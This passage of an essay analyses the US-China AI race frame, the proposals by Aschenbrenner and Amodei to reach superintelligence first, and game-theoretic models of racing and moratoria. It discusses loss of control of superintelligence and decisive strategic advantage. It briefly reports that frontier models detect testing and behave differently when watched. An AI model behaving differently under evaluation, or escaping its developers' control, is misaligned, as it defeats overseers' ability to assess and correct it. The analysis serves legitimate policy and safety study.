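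Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create the evidence for it. Officials cite the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and later cite these as proof that there is a race. American controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, the H800. A Chinese laboratory did well with it, and that success became an argument for more controls. Something similar happened with data centres. R1 seemed to show that a good model needed less computing power than American companies had assumed, yet American officials responded by calling for more energy and faster construction.

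Both responses may have been reasonable. If banned chips were reaching China, the government had a reason to stop them. More efficient methods can also make computing power more valuable, because a company with ten times as many chips can apply the same methods on a larger scale.

The reasoning goes wrong when every possible result counts in favour of the same policy. Suppose an official is 60 percent sure that tighter controls would help, and thinks DeepSeek's next model is equally likely to be good or bad. If a good model would raise the official's confidence to 70 percent, a bad one must lower it to 50, because the two must average 60. An official who treats a good model as proof that controls need tightening, and would have treated a bad one as proof that they work, has learned nothing from R1. The same applies to Xinhua if its writers would have blamed a poor model on American strangulation.

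### The limits of a study of texts

By comparing texts, Liu and Widder can show how people described R1 and what they tried to justify with those descriptions. They cannot show whether the speakers believed what they said, or whether governments would have spent less if the speakers had used other words. The alarm about DeepSeek did not cause Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, because OpenAI and its partners announced it on 21 January 2025, six days before Schumer's first remarks. Years of earlier talk about a race may have helped cause it.

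Posts on a website are also a poor sample of public opinion. The AI Now Institute's *(Un)Seeing China through Platform Trace Data* warns researchers not to infer people's intentions from Chinese platforms without considering how the platforms rank and moderate posts. Censorship affects what people write, too. A DeepSeek engineer who wrote a widely read blog post in September 2026 broke off a remark about communism for fear it would not get past the censors.

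Liu and Widder write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because officials may be exaggerating a real race. Whether China is racing, and for what, depends on what its government and companies are trying to do.

### What the Chinese government wants

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out the government's main programme, AI+, in August 2025. Its targets are for how widely people use AI rather than for how capable it is. Smart devices and AI agents should reach more than 70 percent of their potential use in six broad areas, including industry, science and public services, by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

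The Communist Party used more competitive language in its proposals for the five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026. It called on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI, but was referring to using AI in industry. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, had also called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence". The first could describe an ordinary chatbot, so an English reader's view of Chinese policy may depend on which translation they read.

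Many analysts conclude that Beijing is competing for something else. NPR's *As US focuses on perfecting AI models, China wants to become better* (2026) describes "two different AI races", and Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) compares the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon. Even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI, has published research on adoption. In the commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a working group describes how free Chinese models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI at low cost, but still calls this a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades.

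Adoption may be Beijing's second choice, however. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes the focus on cheap, widely used models largely to the chip shortage caused by American export controls. If China obtained enough advanced chips, its government might pay more attention to the frontier, and the AI+ targets would not show what it was planning.

There is also direct evidence that Chinese leaders think in terms of a race. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*, the 2017 national plan named a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. The following year, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in global technological competition and spoke of a "lead goose effect", comparing the leading country to the bird at the front of a flock. The German broadcaster DW reported that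 Xi praised Chinese models for "competing in a race to the top" in his 2026 New Year address. He appears to have meant competition over quality, not safety.

These aims can change. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as leaders revised their view of the country's technology and economy. American policy has also been inconsistent. The US government has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that Washington hasn't always behaved as if it were racing. A government that believed the next few months would decide everything would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the chips.

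### What the Chinese laboratories want

Chinese companies have been more open about wanting to reach the frontier. The *'DeepSeek' directory* on gwern.net lists an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, under the English title "We're Done Following. It's Time to Lead." An editor may have chosen that title, but other executives have gone further. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the goal.

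Their models make these ambitions credible. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a version of V4, which trailed the American models on benchmarks, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. In September, Rapley still judged that China lagged. The Chinese companies follow closely and sometimes nearly catch up, which is roughly what we would expect if they were trying to lead with fewer chips.

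Some of this progress may depend on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in February 2026 of "free-riding" on American research, according to headlines collected by the Hoover Institution. The State Department later sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments about theft from American laboratories, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who describe the cable, object that a technical practice has become a tool of American diplomacy.

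If the accusations are true, the companies want frontier capabilities badly enough to break a competitor's rules, but they also need a competitor to copy. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader at low cost. It is less useful for overtaking, because a laboratory that has caught up has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation would therefore be much better evidence that Chinese laboratories are competing at the frontier than that they are about to win.

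Giving the models away is hard to explain if the companies hope to dominate everyone with them, since rivals can download them too. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) offers other explanations, including gaining prestige, reducing American companies' revenue, and winning customers for Chinese cloud services. It also warns that the openness may not last. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both seeking to go public in the summer of 2026, according to DW, and shareholders may be less willing to give models away.

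*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages from a blog post by the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu, who writes code that makes AI chips run efficiently and expects AI to do that job equally well within a year. Liu reasons that if he or she slowed the work down, other companies' models would still improve and end Liu's career, and so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot be trusted to share the most advanced AI, and that Anthropic in particular should not control it.

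Americans make the same argument about China. Each side fears what the other would do with the technology and concludes that it should build it too. The rivals in the post are two companies, Anthropic and DeepSeek, rather than two nations. Liu Shengyu's fear could be sincere and even well founded without justifying the work, because it might also be a reason to seek limits on both companies.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that China is racing to AGI. Several Chinese companies are trying to build the most capable AI they can. The government wants China to lead, but its published targets mostly concern the use of AI, and there is little public evidence of a crash programme for AGI. A secret programme is possible, but it would need a great many chips, which China is short of.

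China's aims matter for what the United States may do. If the main rivals are companies, and their government cares more about the adoption of AI than about reaching superintelligence first, Beijing might accept limits on the most dangerous training without giving up its own goals. It is less likely to accept them if it is set on getting to superintelligence first. American officials can find out partly by proposing such limits.

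### Chinese criticism of the race frame

Chinese official outlets have published some of the clearest criticism of the race frame. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion article in the state-run weekly *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná (2026) says that talk of a race is "not politically neutral" and cites OpenAI's statement that the United States "can and must win". Paraná also describes a security dilemma in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and Chinese advances then prompt more restrictions. The article, which appeared after Xi and Trump discussed AI in Washington that September, recommends regular talks about incidents and misuse.

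The *Global Times*, another state outlet, took a harder line the same month. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang, a Fudan University scholar, as saying that fear of China is pushing safety aside in American policy. Xin adds that international rules should not "lock in existing technological advantages". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman objected to "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead.

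China has an obvious interest in this criticism. The country that is behind gains if the leader slows down or lifts its export controls, and it loses if a treaty keeps every country at its current level. Rapley thinks Beijing would welcome a slowdown in American AI but does not intend to slow down in return. State media also drop the objection to races when China seems to be winning one, as Xinhua did with R1. Chen's article ends with an analyst's boast that the United States will not be able to hold China back.

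But Paraná's argument does not depend on the publisher's motives, and many American critics also make it. A reader can accept the account of the security dilemma and still ask Beijing to act on it, for example by disclosing how its leading laboratories test for dangerous capabilities. Xin's complaint also has some force, because a slowdown designed to keep one country ahead gives the other little reason to join, no matter how good the safety case is.

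### The duty to describe a rival accurately

Few American voters can read the AI+ plan, and few Chinese readers have attended an American congressional hearing, so they depend on officials and journalists to tell them what the other country is doing. They may accept weaker safety rules or pay for new weapons because of what they hear. Anyone who asks for such sacrifices has a duty to describe the rival accurately. The rival cannot easily correct mistakes, because listeners will discount whatever it says in its own defence.

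An accurate description starts by saying who the rival is. "DeepSeek has released a model about as good as OpenAI's" is a claim that other people can test. "China is racing us to AGI" adds a claim about what a government intends, and replaces a company with a country of 1.4 billion people. The speaker may have evidence for both claims, but needs to give it separately. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, whose author had spent 35 years helping American companies in China, accepts that the security concerns are real but expresses worry that Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding of the contest.

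The duty applies equally to people who want to reduce tensions. Anyone who cites the AI+ targets but leaves out Kimi K3 misleads the public about how near Chinese companies are to the frontier. Underestimating a rival can be disastrous, as the case for building the atomic bomb in 1942 shows.

Officials often have to speak before they know enough. They can still say, "We don't know whether Beijing wants AGI, but its companies are close enough that we have to plan for it." That would be a good argument for better intelligence and stronger security at American laboratories, but a weak one for skipping safety tests. This is one reason a speaker might prefer to sound more certain.

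### People treated as the rival's agents

Inaccurate descriptions can also harm people who have no part in the contest. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024), Kerry McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on much older fears of Asian people. Some speakers describe the race as a conflict between civilizations, not governments. One journalist attributed China's advantage in AI to Confucius and the "docility" of its citizens. In 2023 an American general suggested that the US military would use AI more ethically because American society is "Judeo-Christian".

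Governments can negotiate and change their policies, but nobody can negotiate away a culture or an ancestry. If the rival is described as a civilization, anyone who seems to belong to it becomes a suspect. McInerney cites the FBI director's 2018 statement that China was a "whole-of-society" threat, and a 2021 Senate bill that would have barred Chinese citizens from getting visas for graduate study in science and technology.

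Such suspicion has harmed people in the United States before. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japanese carmakers for unemployment in Detroit, two men there beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman with no connection to Japan or its car industry. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which was meant to catch people stealing trade secrets for China. *MIT Technology Review* found that it had grown to cover almost any case with a link to China, and that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

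McInerney collected news stories through daily alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and selected the relevant ones, so the sample shows that this language exists but cannot be used to estimate how common it is. McInerney's evidence also does not show that talk about AI has caused attacks or prosecutions. Chin's killers were angry about cars, and the China Initiative covered many technologies. The 88 percent figure is hard to interpret alone, because Chinese intelligence services may prefer to recruit people with family in China. The stronger evidence of unfairness is that the China Initiative, a programme against spying, expanded to people whom nobody accused of spying.

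Chinese espionage is real, and governments have to investigate it, but ancestry is a very poor guide to who is a spy. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 researchers of Chinese descent are passing on secrets, and that investigators have a test that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. The test would wrongly flag about 1,000 people, so about 99 percent of the suspects would be innocent. Investigators can avoid most of this harm by starting from evidence about a particular person, such as an undisclosed payment or a copied file.

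Innocent researchers would suffer so that everyone else could feel safer, though it might not make anyone safer. American laboratories employ many scientists born in China. If the United States drives them away, it will lose people it needs, and China may well hire them.

The suspicion extends to people who merely talk to the other side. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that allies of the technology industry criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese scholars to a panel on AI's threat to human existence. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* accuses Beijing of interfering in American arguments about the technology. If it is, Americans should know. Evidence of covert payments or fake accounts would justify exposing the people responsible, but a scholar's nationality is not such evidence. The two governments could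 not agree on limits to AI unless Chinese and American experts met to discuss them.

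## Proposals to reach superintelligence first

In 2024, two essays used rivalry with China as an argument for reaching superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, published *Situational Awareness* in June, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz credits these essays with doing the most to spread the idea. Aschenbrenner and Amodei were writing about a lead that might decide every later contest. If their claims are true, that lead would justify far greater risks than competition for a market, which a country can lose and win back.

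### Aschenbrenner and the two-year lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of superintelligence depends on how close the race is. If the United States is only two months ahead of China when AI systems begin to improve themselves, it will have to hurry through the most dangerous period. If it is two years ahead, it can give up part of that lead, for example by pausing for six months or giving much of its computing power to safety research.

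He would negotiate with China only once it was clear that the United States would win. The Americans would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He calls the hope of an earlier treaty "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke it might need only a few months to gain a permanent advantage.

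Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis, so he stood to gain if investors believed him. His forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security as AI advanced, but it has loosened its controls on chip exports.

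### Amodei and the entente

Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The members would secure their supplies, build quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would combine the threat of military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

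Amodei later added a limit in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he asks democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder reports. By the autumn he was also calling for slower AI development.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. They would have to enforce their chip controls properly and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic wants this lead for reasons close to Aschenbrenner's. In a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate. But Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

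### What the argument assumes

The argument for getting there first needs four premises:

1. The first to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If we do not reach it first, a rival will.
3. The rival's victory would be far worse than ours.
4. We can control what we build.

Mateusz observes that people usually debate whether to race without directly discussing such premises. The premises also come in weaker and stronger versions. For instance, an AI that gives one country dominance may be possible in principle, but the United States may not be able to build one in the next ten years. A government's case for racing depends on the stronger version.

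### Whether the winner could dominate everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a set of advantages sufficient to enable whoever holds them "to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than being the strongest. The United States, for example, has the world's most powerful armed forces but cannot dictate policy to China.

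Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He expects superintelligence to create a similar gap within a few years, because billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that even nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

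The Gulf War is a good example of winning a battle but not of dominating a country, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, even without nuclear weapons. Mateusz adds that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, and later in Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far more powerful than its opponents.

Nuclear weapons make domination harder still. If a rival had 500 warheads and new technology destroyed 99 percent of them, the remaining five could destroy five cities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman say that the United States isn't willing to risk losing even one major city in a war with China. The United States would therefore need to be nearly certain that the technology would work, without ever having tested it in a real nuclear war. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI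 Race* cites, thinks that nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

A decisive strategic advantage may still be possible, since we are poor judges of what something far more intelligent than us could do. But the first premise also depends on speed, as Katzke and Futerman point out. If military capabilities improve gradually, rivals will have time to copy them or to interfere. One country can gain a permanent lead only if progress around the level of superintelligence is extremely fast.

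### Whether a rival would get there anyway

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that China could join the race "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, without saying that it was already racing. He argued that China could then outbuild the United States, since in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole American grid has, and that it could steal the key methods from poorly defended American laboratories.

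Several Chinese companies are now close to the frontier and say they want to build superintelligence, though the government's published targets are mostly about adoption. Mateusz worries that a public American crash programme would prompt China to pursue superintelligence, which would make the second premise self-fulfilling.

In its policy paper, Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as talented and only months behind, but attributes their position largely to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the copying of American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip-maker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If China depends this heavily on American technology, it could not quickly overtake an American industry that had slowed down. China might still reach superintelligence eventually, which is a reason to seek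 an agreement or tighten the controls, but a much weaker reason to hurry.

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Skipping a safety test speeds up the leader but adds to everyone's danger, while stopping a shipment of smuggled chips slows the rival without making any American system less safe. Most of Anthropic's recommendations aim to slow the rival, and someone who accepts all four premises should prefer that approach wherever it works. The drawback is that China may see the restrictions as an attempt to keep it permanently weak.

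### Whose victory would be worse

Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for fearing a Chinese victory is that it might be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Robots that obeyed one leader perfectly would remove this check on their power, and AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent. He cites the Chinese Communist Party's treatment of the Uyghurs and of Hong Kong as evidence of what it might do. He supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

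This is a serious argument, and it applies to the United States too. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if America stayed democratic. But the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over both foreigners and their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. A race increases this risk, because a government hurrying to build a superintelligence in secret cannot consult the public about it.

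A weaker form of the third premise can survive this objection. Suppose that an American victory has a 20 percent chance of ending in permanent dictatorship and a Chinese victory has an 80 percent chance. Who won would still matter a great deal. But an American victory would reduce the chance of permanent dictatorship by 60 percentage points, rather than the 100 points it would if America were certain to remain free and China certain to become a permanent dictatorship. The benefit of an American victory, and the risks worth taking for it, would therefore be only 60 percent as large.

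Amodei's limit on how democracies use AI addresses this problem, if somebody can enforce it. Courts and elections constrain a president today partly because officials and soldiers might refuse an illegal order. A president who no longer needed those officials and soldiers could ignore the limit. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to obey constitutional principles over its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an unlawful order, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it would.

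Current Affairs mocks the entente as a story about "the Good Democracies" and "the Bad Autocracies". This gives too little weight to the evidence of Chinese repression, but it identifies a gap in the case for the entente. Most people live in neither the United States nor China and would have no vote in either, and a democracy can treat its own citizens well while treating foreigners badly. Someone in Brazil or Kenya might reasonably prefer an American victory to a Chinese one and still object to any country having that much power over them.

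### Whether the winner could control what it builds

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and proposes a lead over rivals as the solution. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that if the first premise is true, it would be both more likely and more harmful. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Progress fast enough to outpace rivals would also outpace safety research, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable one a few weeks later.

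It is also hard to tell when a system is safe. Frontier models can often detect when researchers are testing them and sometimes behave differently because of it, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A laboratory in a hurry might continue on the strength of a good test result that should have made it doubt the test.

A lead helps only if the leading country uses it to pause. If being a few months behind could mean being "permanently left behind", as Aschenbrenner writes, a country with a two-year lead could reasonably pause for five months, but one with a six-month lead would be reckless to do so. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, which is much closer to the two-month lead he considers than to the two-year one. By his own reasoning, racing from that position would be very dangerous unless the United States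 first extended its lead.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Tegmark (2024) rejects the entente strategy. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides would lose if either reached superintelligence, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His argument holds if nobody can control superintelligence. If control is difficult but possible, the winner may benefit, and the chance of controlling it depends on how much time the winner has.

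### How racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then ask what China would do if it saw an American project nearing success.

China would have a strong reason to attack first, perhaps by hacking data centres or bombing a few of them. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and there would be no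 time to spare for safety.

Theft creates a similar problem. If China can steal the American project's results, it will keep up at much lower cost, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Fear of a rival's AI may not lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country is likely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like a harmless activity. It adds that either country might do so if it could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Aschenbrenner also worries about an attack, and expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous". The late deal he proposes with China is partly meant to prevent a last attempt at sabotage.

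Another reply is that governments don't have to be certain that superintelligence would be decisive in order to race. An American president might put the chance at one in five and race as insurance. Chinese leaders who were equally unsure would be less likely to start a war to stop the United States, which would make racing less obviously self-defeating. But the expected benefit of winning would also be smaller, so the president would have less reason to accept other dangers, such as losing control of the superintelligence.

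Aschenbrenner's best argument is that an agreement not to build superintelligence would be unstable, as complete nuclear disarmament would have been during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. If both had given up all their warheads, the first to cheat could have dominated the other.

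Katzke and Futerman answer that cheating would be visible because building superintelligence with current methods would require very large data centres. A treaty could also leave most AI alone, so countries could keep competing in medicine, business software and even many military systems, and inspectors would not have to examine all of them. Katzke and Futerman concede that cheating would be harder to detect if better algorithms allowed smaller data centres to do the job. An agreement might therefore fail after, say, ten years, but ten years of safety research would still be very valuable.

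Inspections would not have to be perfect either, because Katzke and Futerman think the contest is an assurance problem. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each side, mutual racing at 1, racing alone at 2, and restraint against a racing rival at 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but each side needs less trust the worse a race would be for both.

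### National survival and everyone's survival

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which restraint is the wrong choice. Suppose that American leaders are about to build superintelligence. They see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead if they hold back. They consider Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, since the United States would not survive in either case. They should then go ahead, because holding back would double the chance of the worst outcome.

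The calculation changes if everyone's interests count. Suppose that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, the chance that anyone loses control is a tenth of 20 percent, or 2 percent. If it goes ahead, the chance is 10 percent. The United States would be adding 8 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe for humanity in order to remove an 18 percent chance of Chinese domination. Even if an American victory would do no harm, going ahead is better for the world only if Chinese domination would be more than about 44 percent as bad as losing control (8 divided by 18).

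Losing control of a superintelligence could mean human extinction, whereas a dictatorship, however long it lasted, would leave people alive who might one day end it. Arthur Compton, who had pressed for a faster atomic bomb project in 1942, took an extreme position on a similar choice. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

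Officials might well accept a risk of losing control in order not to fall behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would accept a risk of more than 10 percent.

### The "Racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of how the size of a lead and the hostility between rivals affect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. The probability of a disaster is one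 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. The highest such level is the size of the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

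| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 | 0% |

The middle row shows why. If the follower accepts defeat, it has a 50 percent chance of an outcome it values at 0.6, which is worth 0.3 on average. It can overtake only with a safety level just under 0.3, which makes victory worth slightly less than defeat, so it has no reason to overtake. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, while defeat would be worth only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The follower would then overtake, and the winner would be less safe than the leader had been at 0.5.

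In general, if the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can get almost *s* minus the lead by overtaking, and (1 − enmity) × *s* by losing. The follower does better by overtaking when enmity × *s* is greater than the lead. To prevent this, the leader has to keep *s* at or below the lead divided by enmity.

In this model, a bigger lead is safer, as Aschenbrenner argues, if enmity stays the same. With an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 40 percent. But a campaign to gain a lead can also raise enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5 and the chance of disaster doesn't fall.

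Enmity depends on what each side believes about the other, so a hostile description of a rival can raise it. Chhabra (2025), for example, testified to the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party "seeks run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. An American who believes this will think a Chinese victory would be worse than they had thought. In the two-team case, however, if the United States is ahead, *China's* enmity limits how safe the United States can be, because the follower decides whether to cut corners and overtake. Chinese leaders can read American essays about military superiority and an "eternal 1991", and may conclude that an American victory would destroy their state.

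A hostile description of a rival may be true, and people would then need to hear it even if it made the race more dangerous. But because such a description can increase enmity, the duty to make it accurate is stronger.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much the teams know about each other's capabilities. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1. If neither knows any capabilities, even its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead, which is one third on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to sacrifice safety, because a small sacrifice will decide the race.

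Katzke and Futerman's call for inspections only seems to conflict with this, because inspections and benchmark scores provide different information. A rival can learn from published benchmark scores how close the race is, whereas inspecting a data centre can show whether a country is keeping a promise not to race at all. The teams in "Racing to the precipice" cannot make such a promise and can only decide how careful to be while racing.

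### When a moratorium would be in a state's interest

"Racing to the precipice" assumes that, for a team, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a rival it hates completely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when two selfish states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, a temporary halt to its development.

In their game, each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins faces no such risk. The best decision depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the result is, and how bad it would be to lose control. The last of these is expressed as a multiple of the value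 of a safe win, so a 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

The table applies their formulas to four cases. The first number in each row is the cost above which a joint pause is stable, because neither state would gain by racing while the other paused. The second is the cost above which each state would pause even if the other raced.

| Situation | Joint pause is stable above | Both pause regardless above |
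| --- | --- | --- |
| States level, winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, with a winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first, but one state leads by 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first case, both states race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe victory. If the harm is more than 8.9 times the benefit, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between those values they face an assurance problem, and either joint racing or a joint pause can last. If human extinction is much more than nine times as bad as a safe victory is good, even a very selfish state should pause, as long as it believes the 15 percent figure.

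The last row is a problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want a lead first and an agreement afterwards, because a lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing. The follower would probably lose a slow, safe contest, so it has more to gain from the risk of racing. With a lead of 0.2 and a cost of losing control between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

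Amodei's proposal that the leader promise to share the benefits would make a joint pause easier to sustain. If the promise cut the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the cost needed for a stable joint pause with a lead of 0.1 would fall from 2.8 to about 1.7. But the follower would have to believe the promise, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break it without fear of punishment.

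The game may overstate the benefits of a pause because it assumes that pausing removes all the danger and that one of the states eventually wins safely. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15 to 10 percent, states would have much less reason to accept one. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each state chooses only once, although real governments could pause now and race later. There are only two players, and each can only race or halt. The loser never finishes its own superintelligence. Both states agree on how bad a loss of control would be, and neither state's policy is influenced by elections or companies.

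Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize how harmful losing control would be. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order of the same year. The trend among governments is less clear than they suggest, because President Trump had revoked the order more than a year before the paper appeared. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to look carefully at the assumptions about risk.

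### When regulation helps

A state that accepts a moratorium, or wants to slow a race at home, has to regulate its own developers. Researchers use evolutionary models to study how those developers might respond. In these models, developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best move, and researchers track which habits spread.

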